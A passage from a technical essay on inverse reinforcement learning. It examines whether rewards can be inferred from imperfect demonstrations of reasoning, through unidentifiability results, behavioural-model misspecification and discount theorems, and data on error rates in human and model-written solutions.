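where ζ(s, a) is never negative and is zero for every action that π sometimes takes. The terms in V are potential shaping again, with Φ = −V. The penalties apply only to actions the demonstrator avoids, and they can be of any size, including zero.

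If the solver from the last section had always used method A, the feasible set would contain many reward functions, but none would give another method a higher reward than A. The solver actually used all three methods, so the set again contains only reward functions that give all three the same reward. If A is better, the true reward function isn't in the set.

### One observation, two unknowns

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the demonstrator is competent. They describe behaviour as a *planner* p applied to a reward R. A planner is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, so p(R) = π, and it contains all of the demonstrator's skill, biases and false beliefs. They also assume that the observer already knows what the demonstrator would do in every situation and only has to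 split that policy into p and R.

No amount of data determines the split. For any policy and any reward, some planner leads from the reward to the policy, because a planner could ignore the reward and return π regardless. At least four pairs fit the author of the three lines about Beth's cookies:

- a perfect maximiser, whose reward is 1 for the correct answer
- a perfect minimiser, whose reward is −1 for the correct answer
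- someone who would write the same lines whatever the reward was, and whose reward is zero
- someone who always takes the highest immediate reward, and who gets 1 for each line that the author in fact writes

All four predict the same solutions to every future problem. But a model trained to maximise the second reward would avoid the correct answer every time.

Opposite rewards can explain the same ordinary behaviour. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a full house at poker and calls instead of folding. Maybe she wants the money and has worked out that very few hands beat hers. Or maybe she wants Bob to win, because it would flatter him, and his confidence has convinced her that he has one of those few hands. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other in this situation. We could learn more by watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards, but only if we already assume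 that she is fairly sensible.

Caution doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann use an existing theorem about *regret*, the gap between a policy's total reward and the best achievable total. For any policy a machine adopts, its regret under some reward is at least half of the largest regret possible. Since every reward fits the demonstrations, they can't rule out that reward.

### Does simplicity pick out the right pair?

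When too many theories fit the evidence, the usual advice is to prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. For any pair that fits the behaviour, applying p to R gives π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. The last two pairs in the list need only π and a few extra instructions, so they are close to this lower limit. Negating a pair (p, R) to get (−p, −R) also takes only a few instructions, so the minimiser is about as simple as the maximiser.

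This holds for any reasonable programming language, but Armstrong and Mindermann define a reasonable language as one in which these operations add little to a program's length, and every agreed definition similarly assumes the result. Showing that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest is also a weaker result than it sounds. A simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for every extra bit, so a pair that is 20 bits longer is about a million times less likely. If the sensible account of the demonstrator were the shortest program for the behaviour, it could still be far more probable than the two degenerate ones.

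Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need the sensible account to be clearly longer than the degenerate ones, but they only conjecture that it is. Their evidence is that a sensible account has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that people disagree about which choices are irrational and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. This is decent evidence that judging someone irrational adds information that isn't in the behaviour, but it doesn't show how much. The complexity of human biases isn't enough to show that the sensible account is longer, because any program for human behaviour has to be very long.

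Replacing the maximiser with a minimiser doesn't depend on the conjecture. A program that picks the smallest number is about as long as one that picks the largest, and which is a few bits shorter depends on the language. They also take the same time to run, so preferring fast programs doesn't help. This part of the argument seems right, and is enough to show that behaviour and simplicity together can't determine even the sign of a reward.

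In IRL, the split between planner and reward matters because the method takes R from its original planner and gives it to a new one that maximises it. The same trick works in physics, where a "law" that just lists everything that happens also fits all the evidence, but that does little harm to anyone who only wants to predict what happens.

### What near-optimality adds

If the demonstrator is near-optimal, the planner more or less maximises the reward. A surprisingly low standard is enough to exclude the minimiser. Write J_min(R) for the lowest total that any policy could get under R. Since the best policy for −R is the worst one for R, the demonstrator's gaps under the two rewards add up to

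$$\big[J^{*}(R) - J^{\pi}(R)\big] + \big[J^{*}(-R) - J^{\pi}(-R)\big] = J^{*}(R) - J_{\min}(R).$$

If we scale rewards so that the best policy scores 1 more than the worst, the demonstrator's shortfalls from optimal under R and under −R add up to 1, so they can't both be below 0.5. Assuming the demonstrator is within ε of optimal, for any ε below 0.5, therefore rules out R or −R. A demonstrator who scores better than halfway between the worst and best policies is good enough to determine the sign of the reward.

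Finer questions need a better demonstrator. Here are three possible rewards for the solver who picks A, B and C 80, 15 and 5 percent of the time:

| Rewards for A, B, C | Best method | Solver's gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 | A | 0.125 |
| 0.8, 1, 0 | B | 0.21 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | C | 0.875 |

If we know that the solver's gap is at most 0.15, only the first reward is possible. A looser bound of 0.25 also allows the second, and then we can't tell from the demonstrations whether A or B is the best method, even though the solver picks A more than five times as often. Much of what people would like to learn from reasoning traces depends on similarly fine comparisons, such as whether an extra check is worth the space it takes.

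Assuming that the demonstrator is near-optimal doesn't rule out a reward that gives 1 for each line the demonstrator writes. The demonstrator maximises that reward perfectly, and a model trained on it can only learn to copy. To rule it out, we have to restrict the reward, for example to functions of a short list of features like Abbeel and Ng's.

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like these *normative*, meaning that they can't be learned from behaviour alone. Some of them are easy to justify in mathematics. Cobbe and colleagues gave their writers instructions and could check the answers, so we needn't worry that the writers were trying to get Beth's problem wrong. But suppose a writer checks every sum three times. The writer may think that checking is worth the effort, or may just have a nervous habit. If we assume the writer is close to optimal, we are choosing the first explanation.

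### Writing the errors into the model

The demonstrator can be far from optimal if the behavioural model describes its errors well. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses a model with two kinds of error written in by hand, false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*. Hyperbolic discounting multiplies a reward at delay d by 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1 and delays in days, 110 dollars tomorrow is worth 55 now, so the agent prefers 100 dollars today. If the 100 dollars is 30 days away and the 110 dollars is 31 days away, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so the agent plans to wait for the larger amount but abandons that plan when day 30 arrives.

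Evans and colleagues describe a small grid world in which an agent sets off toward a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut store on the way, and eats there. This makes little sense for an optimal agent, which would have continued to the cafe if it preferred the cafe, or gone to a donut store closer to the start if it preferred donuts. It makes sense for a *naive* agent, who prefers the cafe overall but doesn't foresee the temptation. A *sophisticated* agent foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the store. Evans and colleagues put a prior on the agent's preferences, beliefs, discounting, noise, and whether it is naive or sophisticated, then used Bayes' theorem to infer them jointly from the route.

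In one example, an agent makes three trips, eating donuts on two and taking the long way round to the cafe on the third. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the detour as noise. The full model, which allows for time inconsistency, gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% (±7 points) agreed that the agent prefers the cafe. Because people were split roughly evenly, this is weak evidence that the model makes inferences the way people do. The full model's inference still differs from that of standard IRL, which infers a preference for the more frequent choice.

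Nobody knows the true preferences of an imaginary diner, so Evans and colleagues could only compare the model with human judges. The judges also needed context to favor temptation as an explanation. In one experiment, 120 people first saw evidence that the agent liked the cafe, and rated temptation as the best explanation. In another, 71 people had no such evidence and didn't know whether the agent was well informed. They rated false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation.

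The extra information in this approach is a list of possible errors, with a formula for each. If the demonstrator makes an error that isn't on the list, the model attributes it to the wrong cause. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A model whose list contains only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

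A simpler kind of error is a slip, where someone tries to do the right thing and fails. *Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong et al., 2020) models a person's capability as the probability that an intended action succeeds, so that a robot doesn't mistake a dropped item for an unwanted one. The robot can observe both what the person tried to do and whether it worked, but a written solution usually shows only the result. For example, an answer of "86 cookies" could be a slip in multiplying 8 by 12, or the correct product of other numbers the writer had in mind.

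### Limits on how far the demonstrator can look

Many errors in reasoning occur because the solver didn't search far enough, not because of a slip or a bias. The Boltzmann model handles these errors badly because the probability of an action depends only on its value, not on how hard that value is to discover. Under this model, someone who takes a good option when it is easy to find but misses it when it is hard appears to have changed preferences.

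Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, assume instead that the agent runs a known search algorithm and stops after a limited number of steps. If β is this budget, the probability of an action is an average over possible budgets:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_{\beta} p(\beta)\, \pi(a \mid s; R, \beta).$$

The method fits both R and the distribution p(β) to the observed actions. Running the search again for each budget would be very slow, so Jacob and colleagues use algorithms that can stop at any time with a usable answer. A single run with a budget of 20 also produces the answers for budgets 1 through 19.

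Jacob and colleagues first tested the method in mazes with five exits, on simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. It recovered these budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. These were ideal conditions, because the agents followed exactly the rule that the method assumes. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining wrong predictions came entirely from errors in the inferred rewards, so even under these conditions the method inferred the agents' budgets more accurately than their rewards.

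Chess is the closest of their tests to multi-step reasoning, and there they assumed that every player wants to win instead of inferring a goal. They trained a network on about 6 million human moves to evaluate positions, then fitted search budgets on another 75,000. The budgets were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents, and in games with more time per move, as we would hope if they measure real effort. But the gain in prediction was tiny. The model predicted 44.2% of moves, against 43.8% for the best rival model and 42.1% for imitation without search. The experiment shows that we can estimate a player's effort when we know the goal. IRL has to infer the goal, and for that it would have to know the effort, or at least the form of the search. It is hard to say what search algorithm a person runs when solving a word problem.

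### Learning the errors from known rewards

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the demonstrator's biases from data instead of specifying the planner by hand. They trained a neural network that takes a reward and a map and returns a policy. This requires the demonstrator to plan in the same way across similar tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies to a network that can represent any planner, so Shah and colleagues tested two ways of adding information. In the first, the network learned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards before it inferred the rewards of 1,000 others. In the second, no rewards were known. The network first learned to imitate a simulated optimal agent and then learned the planner and the rewards together, so this method still starts from the assumption that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

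The experiments used 12 simulated demonstrators in random 14-by-14 grids. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, some were over- or underconfident, and half also had Boltzmann noise. The score is the percentage of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner gets when it optimizes the inferred reward.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 67.0 |
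| Assume a Boltzmann demonstrator | 79.7 |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5 |
| Learn both together, starting near optimal | 86.4 |
| Learn both together, with no such start | 2.6 |

The last row is the best experimental evidence for Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. That version predicted the demonstrators' actions best. In new grids with the same rewards and different walls, for example, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal. The learned planner and reward worked well together, but the reward was nearly useless to any other planner, and the accuracy of the predictions did not reveal this.

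The gains in the other rows are real but need careful interpretation. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planner that assumes near-optimality, it scored 98% on the optimal demonstrator and 96% on the naive one, better than any of the learned planners. On a demonstrator with Boltzmann noise, it scored 9%. So the systematic biases in this test were fairly harmless, and noise caused most of the errors. Shah and colleagues suspect that the biased demonstrators usually still reached the best square, which reveals the goal. These experiments don't include a reasoner whose bias leads to the wrong answer, which would be a much harder case.

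Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, leave out the planner altogether. They collect many tasks, each with some recorded behaviour and a set of states whose rewards they know. One network f summarises the behaviour T, and another network g uses the summary to predict the reward of any state S:

$$\min_{f,\,g}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(g(S, f(T)) - R(S)\big)^2\Big].$$

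This is ordinary supervised learning, with behaviour as the input and reward as the output. They prove that with enough data and a flexible enough network, the prediction approaches the average of the rewards paired with that behaviour in the training distribution. Given the behaviour, no plan does better in expectation than one that maximises this average, because a policy's expected total is linear in the reward. That plan may still be poor. If half of the training demonstrators maximised their reward, half minimised it, and both groups behaved the same way, the average reward would be zero and wouldn't favour any policy.

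The method can learn from behaviour that isn't an attempt at the task. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up and place an object, but the demonstrations only showed it reaching toward the target. Policies trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for the true reward, while standard imitation methods made no progress. In a simpler reaching task, some demonstrators aimed at the mirror image of the goal, and the method still did nearly as well as with the true reward. A method that assumes optimality would send the arm to the wrong side, whereas this one uses the labels to detect the reversal, which it couldn't infer from behaviour and simplicity alone.

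The method needs a lot of labels. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. When Schwarzer and colleagues cut this to 80 tasks with 100 labels each, the pick-and-place score fell from 78% to 2% for demonstrations that circled a wrong position. Some inferred rewards also had false peaks in places the labels didn't cover, and the trained policies exploited them.

The guarantee applies only to demonstrators who err in the same ways as those in the training data. For worked solutions, someone would have to collect thousands from similar authors and record what each author was trying to achieve. A verifier can label the final answers, but someone would have to ask each author how much they cared about brevity or being easy to follow, or set those goals in advance.

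## What happens to the inferred reward when the assumption is false?

Without such labels, an IRL method can only use its behavioural model to separate mistakes from preferences. If the model is wrong, the error in the inferred reward depends on what kind of mistakes the demonstrators make.

Suppose the next step in a solution is to divide −12 by 4. The true reward is 1 for keeping the minus sign and writing −3, and 0 for dropping it and writing 3. If the demonstrators randomly drop the sign 30% of the time, then under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 the inferred reward is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher for keeping it than for dropping it. The true gap is 1, so the estimate is a bit low, but a model trained to maximise the inferred reward will still always keep the sign. Its true reward is therefore 1, while the demonstrators average 0.7.

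If the demonstrators share a bad habit of dropping the sign 70% of the time, the same calculation makes dropping it worth 0.85 more than keeping it. A model trained on this reward drops the sign every time and earns a true reward of 0, whereas copying the demonstrators would have earned it 0.3.

Changing β doesn't help, because the inferred gap is ln(0.7/0.3)/β, which favours dropping the sign for every positive β. More demonstrations only make the wrong answer more certain. If β = 1 and both hypotheses start out equally likely, ten demonstrations with seven dropped signs make it about 30 times as likely that dropping the sign is worth 0.85 more than keeping it as that keeping it is worth 0.85 more. After a hundred demonstrations with 70 dropped signs, it is about 5 × 10¹⁴ times as likely.

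The false assumption can't be detected from the quality of the fit either, since the inferred reward reproduces the 70/30 split exactly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general point that a maximum-entropy model can explain any policy that gives every action some probability. The resulting reward is well defined but may not be the agent's own.

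Someone who drops the sign 70% of the time is far from optimal at this step but could still be near-optimal overall. If one problem in twenty contains such a step and the demonstrator does everything else perfectly, the gap is 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035, which is near-optimal for ε = 0.05. The Boltzmann rule still gets the reward for this step backwards, scoring the dropped sign above the correct one. This does little harm on the same mix of problems, because a model that always drops the sign has a gap of only 0.05. If most problems contained such a step, the same model would get most of them wrong.

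### A test for wrong models

How far can a demonstrator depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward goes wrong? In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate turn this into a precise question. Let f be the assumed behavioural model, so that f(R) is the policy it predicts for a reward R, and let g be the process that really produces the behaviour. If the true reward is R*, the observer sees the policy g(R*). Given unlimited data, an IRL algorithm settles on some reward R_H that explains this policy under the assumed model:

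$$f(R_H) = g(R^*).$$

The model f is *robust to misspecification with g* if every such R_H is equivalent to R*, whatever R* is. Skalse and Abate also require that f gives equivalent rewards when it is correct, that g never produces a policy that is impossible under f, and that f and g differ. In the minus-sign example, f is the Boltzmann rule and g is a process that drops the sign 70% of the time. R_H then rewards dropping the sign more than keeping it, while R* does the reverse, so f isn't robust to g.

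Two rewards are equivalent in a weak sense if they have the same optimal policies, and in a stronger sense if they rank all policies in the same order. For example, rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 for methods A, B and C have the same optimal policy as rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5, but they rank B and C differently. This difference would matter to someone training a small model that can't manage method A.

Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards order all policies in the same way exactly when some combination of three changes can turn one into the other: potential shaping, multiplying by a positive number, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average reward. The third change makes no practical difference in text, because each action has only one possible outcome.

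### What the standard models tolerate

The results for the three standard models are as follows.

| Assumed model | Tolerated if the whole ordering must be right | Tolerated if only the optimal policies must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Nothing | Nothing |
| Boltzmann | A wrong β | Any demonstrator whose most frequent actions are exactly the best ones |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on entropy | A class with no simple description |

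The optimality model fails so completely because it treats the demonstrator's actions as the full list of best actions. Suppose methods A and B are equally good, and a demonstrator always uses A out of habit. The model then infers that B is worse than A, so the inferred reward has different optimal policies from the true one. The test counts this as a failure even though the demonstrator acted optimally. The failure is harmless if the goal is only to find a good policy, since always using A is optimal under both rewards. But the model also fails when the demonstrator makes real mistakes. Each list of best actions belongs to exactly one class of equivalent rewards, so if the demonstrator presents a different list, the model always infers a reward from the wrong class.

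The entries for the Boltzmann model follow from a lemma in the same paper. If f gives equivalent rewards when it is correct, it is robust to g exactly when a demonstrator who follows g behaves as f predicts for some reward equivalent to the true one. Of the three changes that preserve the ordering, shaping and moving reward between outcomes don't change Boltzmann behaviour. The third, multiplying the reward by c, has the same effect as multiplying β by c, so a wrong β is the only mistake that leaves the ordering intact. The demonstrator's β may depend on the reward, so people can be more careful about some goals than others, but it has to be the same in every state. A solver who is careful with algebra and sloppy with arithmetic has two β's within one solution, so the guarantee for the ordering no longer applies.

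For the optimal policies alone, the condition is much looser. The Boltzmann model gets them right if and only if the demonstrator's policy π satisfies

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \operatorname*{arg\,max}_a \pi(a \mid s) = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_a Q^*(s,a)$$

for every state s and action a. In words, the demonstrator sometimes takes every action, and in each state the most frequent actions are exactly the best ones. Skalse and Abate expect that most sensible algorithms could do without the first part, because they would treat an action that never occurs as merely rare. The second part is the important one. It doesn't require costly errors to be rarer than cheap ones, or the best action to be common in absolute terms. A solver who uses A 40% of the time and B and C 30% each passes if A is the best method. The people who drop the minus sign 70% of the time fail.

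In writing, this condition can fail even when most of the demonstrator's steps are correct. Suppose a demonstrator writes a correct step 60% of the time, split evenly among three equally good wordings, and writes one particular false step the other 40%. Each correct wording has a probability of 20%, so the false step is the most frequent action, and the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 gives it a reward ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.69 higher than each correct wording. If we treat the three wordings as a single action, the correct step gets the higher reward. Whether a demonstrator meets the condition can therefore depend on how the researcher divides text into actions.

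A solver who usually avoids the best method because they would botch its algebra fails the condition too, however sensible that is.

Skalse and Abate place the maximum causal entropy model somewhere between the other two. Its demonstrators value variety in their later choices as well as the current one, so the action they choose most often isn't always the best one. Suppose method A has one way to finish, with a reward of 1, and method B has five, each with a reward of 0.5. With an entropy weight of 1, the demonstrator chooses each complete solution with probability proportional to e raised to its reward. The probability of choosing B is then 5e^0.5/(5e^0.5 + e) = 0.75, although A's reward is twice as high. An algorithm that assumes maximum causal entropy will interpret this behaviour correctly, but one that assumes the Boltzmann rule will infer that B is better.

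### A slightly wrong discount

All three models also need a discount γ and a rule for how actions change the state. The 2023 theorems imply that a mismatch in either breaks exact equivalence. To find out whether tiny mismatches cause only tiny errors, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced equivalence with a distance between rewards.

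The distance comes from a family called STARC metrics. To compute it, take all the rewards that differ from R only by shaping or by moving reward between outcomes, and pick the smallest one, treating a reward as a long list of numbers. Scale it to length 1 and call the result s(R). Then

$$d(R_1, R_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s(R_1) - s(R_2) \rVert.$$

The distance is 0 if the two rewards order all policies the same way and 1 if they order them in opposite ways. The all-zero reward is at distance 0.5 from every reward under which some policies are better than others. Up to constant factors, the distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on the worst loss from optimising one reward when the other is true.

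Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount differs at all from the demonstrator's, the distance between the inferred reward and the true one cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. An algorithm that ignored the demonstrations and always returned a zero reward would have an equally good guarantee. The theorem holds for every behavioural model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, including all three standard ones, in every environment where actions affect what happens next.

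The proof shifts reward between time steps. Suppose a solver can write the answer immediately or write a checking line first. The solver's true discount factor is 0.99, but the researcher assumes 0.98.

| Reward | Checking line | Answer after checking | Answer straight away |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Inferred | 98.01 | −99 | 0.5 |

Under the true reward and the solver's discount of 0.99, checking first is worth 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. Under the inferred reward and the assumed discount of 0.98, it is also worth 98.01 − 0.98 × 99 = 0.99. Both combinations of reward and discount predict the same behaviour, so no number of demonstrations can rule out the inferred reward. But under the inferred reward with a discount of 0.99, checking first is worth 98.01 − 0.99 × 99 = 0, which is less than the 0.5 for answering straight away.

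In general, adding γ₁x to one reward and subtracting x from the next leaves the total unchanged at discount γ₁ but changes it by (γ₁ − γ₂)x at discount γ₂. However close the two discounts are, a large enough x makes this change outweigh everything else in the total. Measuring the discount more carefully would therefore restore the guarantee only if the measurement were exact. Skalse and Abate note that studies of how people discount the future disagree by a fairly wide margin.

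The same theorem holds for the transition rule. The paper's example is a grid where the ground may be slippery. On slippery ground, a move to the right ends up right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each of these outcomes. Another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Both rewards have the opposite signs for the corresponding outcomes on the left. Behaviour on slippery ground can't distinguish the two rewards, but on firm ground the first favours going right and the second favours going left.

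For written reasoning this second theorem matters less, because the transition rule for text is known exactly. The discount remains a guess.

A wrong guess about the discount can be harmless if the developer also trains with it. Suppose the solver follows the Boltzmann rule with a discount of 0.99, so that their most frequent choice is the best one, and the developer assumes 0.98. The inferred reward reproduces the same choices at 0.98, so the best choice is also the same, and a model trained with that discount will check its work. Problems arise when the developer infers the reward with one discount and trains with another. At a discount of 1, for instance, the inferred reward makes checking first worth −0.99. This can happen even if the original discount was correct. Skalse and Abate show in their later, combined paper that, for any observed behaviour, some of the rewards consistent with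 it come arbitrarily close to being opposites at any other discount.

### How likely is the worst case?

It is hard to imagine anyone valuing a checking line at 98.01 and an answer at −99. But the theorems are about guarantees, and one strange reward is enough to break a guarantee. They don't establish how often an algorithm would return such a reward.

Many algorithms favor small rewards, as Ng and Russell's tie-breaker does. In the checking example, the smallest reward that fits the demonstrations at the assumed discount assigns about 0.166 to the checking line, 0.162 to the answer after it and −0.166 to answering straight away. At the solver's true discount, this reward makes checking first better than answering straight away by 0.49, which is also the true difference, so favoring small rewards removes the problem in this example.

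Skalse and Abate show that the choice of tie-breaker can't do much to restore the guarantee, because any fixed rule for choosing among the candidates fails for some true reward. They also show that the discount problem affects every true reward, since each has a bad alternative that fits the demonstrations equally well. Both points are correct, but they leave open the case that seems most relevant in practice, where the true reward is an ordinary one and the algorithm also looks for ordinary ones. In a small example from the 2023 paper, both rewards are nonzero for only a single transition, so the discount no longer affects which policies are optimal and the negative result disappears. An outcome reward for a correct answer doesn't meet this condition, because many different texts lead to the correct answer and each ends in its own rewarded transition. In long solutions, less unusual rewards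 can also cause the problem. Over 100 steps, discounts of 0.98 and 0.99 give weights that differ by a factor of 2.8, so much smaller reward values are enough.

Another of the 2024 theorems states that for any continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ordering. This happens when the demonstrator is nearly indifferent. Someone who keeps the minus sign 50.1% of the time behaves almost identically to someone who keeps it 49.9% of the time, but the Boltzmann rule gives them opposite preferences. If the demonstrator has a clear preference, a small enough change in the policy won't reverse the inferred ordering.

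A result about probable rewards, instead of all possible ones, would settle the matter. To get one, Skalse and Abate propose finding a set of rewards that contains the true one with probability 1 − δ, making sure the algorithm stays within this set when it can, and proving robustness on the set alone. They leave doing this for realistic sets to others. In experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, which the combined paper cites, wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. The second finding is what we would hope for in typical cases, and we could not have predicted it from a worst-case theorem.

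The theorems' tolerance for a wrong β assumes unlimited data. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested it with limited data in grid worlds, using four kinds of simulated demonstrator that ranged from random to optimal. The experiment paired each demonstrator with each of the four values of β and measured how closely the learner's probability of choosing the best action in new states matched the demonstrator's. With few demonstrations, the method worked best when it assumed a less reliable demonstrator than the real one, and slightly underestimating β was generally safer than overestimating it. The test worlds were small and artificial, but choosing a slightly lower β is easy.

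*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a demonstrator who is still learning the task and so is non-optimal for much of the record. Knowing only that the learner's average shortfall shrinks to zero over time is generally not enough to recover all of its preferences, because its behavior needn't reveal how it ranks the worse actions. If the learner also follows something like the Boltzmann rule, the paper can bound the largest error in the inferred reward, based on how often the learner visited each state. Early mistakes can therefore be useful evidence, provided they have the assumed form. The paper acknowledges that the Boltzmann assumption is a strange one for a learner, since a perfectly Boltzmann agent would already have to know the value of every action.

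*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes only that a reward close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour, rather than the true reward itself. The inferred reward then carries over to new environments about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour does, apart from the usual estimation error. A demonstrator with the wrong temperature is a special case, equivalent to one whose reward is scaled by a constant factor, and the loss grows with the square of the mismatch. Small departures from the model therefore cause little loss, which is much better than the worst-case theorems suggest.

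However, this guarantee is only as good as the demonstrator. For the people who drop the minus sign 70% of the time, the reward that explains their behaviour favours dropping it by 0.85, while the true reward favours keeping it by 1. The theorem allows the inferred reward to be as bad as the habit it came from. Kim and colleagues test maximum entropy on deliberately imperfect demonstrators, with a separate temperature for each, but no choice of positive temperatures could correct a habit like this one.

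## Are demonstrations of reasoning near-optimal?

The people who drop the minus sign 70% of the time are hypothetical. To find out whether habits like theirs are a problem in practice, we need to know how often, and in what ways, the people and models who write worked solutions go wrong. We also need a true reward to judge them by. Three are plausible for reasoning: 1 for a correct final answer, 1 for a correct answer only if every step is valid, and 1 for a correct answer minus a penalty for length. Four common departures from optimal reasoning score differently under these rewards.

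| Departure | Correct answer | Correct answer, valid steps | Correct answer, minus length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Non-optimal | Non-optimal | Non-optimal |
| Right answer, invalid step | Optimal | Non-optimal | Optimal if short |
| Detours and repetition | Optimal | Optimal if the steps are valid | Non-optimal |
| Polished solution without the search | Optimal | Optimal unless it skips needed steps | Close to optimal |

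### Easy problems with checked answers

The case for near-optimality is strongest for problems like Beth's. *KisMATH* (2025) compared 1,000 GSM8K test answers with those of OpenAI's o3 model and examined the disagreements. It found that 11 of the GSM8K answers were wrong and 9 questions were ambiguous. If the true reward is 1 for a correct answer, the people who wrote the solutions have a gap of about 0.01, or 0.02 if we count the ambiguous questions against them. Either way, they are near-optimal for ε = 0.05. The comparison misses any mistake that o3 shares, but there would have to be about 30 such mistakes to change this conclusion.

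Strong models now do well on much harder standard problems. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol seemed to get wrong on every attempt. On three collections drawn from textbooks, exams and olympiad-style exercises, they attributed only 4 of 152 such failures to the model. The rest came from faulty questions, faulty reference answers, or grading programs that rejected correct answers written in a different form. After corrections, the model scored between 90% and 95% on these collections.

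A developer with a verifier can shrink the gap further by discarding every demonstration with a wrong answer. The remaining demonstrations are optimal under the outcome reward, but they cover only the problems the demonstrator solved, which tend to be the easier ones. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026), the strong model used as a demonstrator solved only 768 of 2,500 competition problems unaided, so filtering would remove more than two thirds of the problems.

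The assumption that demonstrations are near-optimal can be true, at least for easy problems with checked answers and a reward that depends only on the answer. But then we infer that the writers wanted correct answers, which we already knew. To learn scores for the steps, we need the demonstrator to be near-optimal under a reward that depends on the steps.

### Wrong answers on hard problems

The gap is larger on research-level physics, even under the outcome reward. Ansari and colleagues also reviewed three collections of original questions written by experts. The table shows average accuracy over four attempts after their corrections.

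| Collection | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics part of Humanity's Last Exam | 78.7% | 75.7% | 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) | 87.2% | 85.2% | 78.1% |
| CritPt (research-style problems) | 87.5% | 78.2% | 54.6% |

With ε = 0.05, none of these models is near-optimal on any of the three collections. GPT-5.6-Sol comes closest, with gaps from about 0.13 to 0.21. At least one of its four attempts is right on 91% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions, so a developer who could recognise the right attempt would have much better demonstrations than the model's average attempt.

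Correct solutions are hard to recognise because the reference answers are also written by fallible people. Reviewers repaired 29 of the 50 expert-written questions in CMT-Benchmark and dropped one, because either the question or the answer was flawed. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's measured accuracy was 47.3% before the review, a gap of 0.53 from perfect accuracy. After the review the gap was 0.21, but this figure covers 116 questions instead of 202, so the two aren't strictly comparable. A filter that used the original answers would have rejected some correct solutions and kept some wrong ones.

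Wrong answers may do surprisingly little harm in plain imitation, so demonstrations that are non-optimal under the outcome reward can still be useful for training. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 50 traces by a reasoning model, all with correct answers, and it solved 19.3% of a set of competition problems. When they used 50 traces with wrong answers instead, it solved 21.2%. Du and colleagues think that many steps in the failed traces were still sound. With only 50 examples, the model was probably learning a style of working more than any particular fact, so I wouldn't expect the same result from a large collection of wrong answers.

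### Right answers from invalid steps

Reasoning errors that don't change the final answer are harder to count, because someone has to read the steps. In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students graded solutions by two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to 146 competition problems. The models got 117 answers right (80.1%), but the graders found the reasoning sound in only 58 cases (39.7%), so about half of the correct answers came with flawed reasoning. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models got 13 of 31 answers right, but none with sound reasoning.

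Under the outcome reward these models have a gap of 0.2. If the reward also requires valid steps, the gap is 0.6.

The graders failed a solution if it had one unjustified step. One of their error categories was guessing, where the solver tests a few cases, spots a pattern and doesn't prove it. Guessing is a sensible strategy for someone who only needs the answer, so some of the "flaws" are good choices under the reward these models were trained on.

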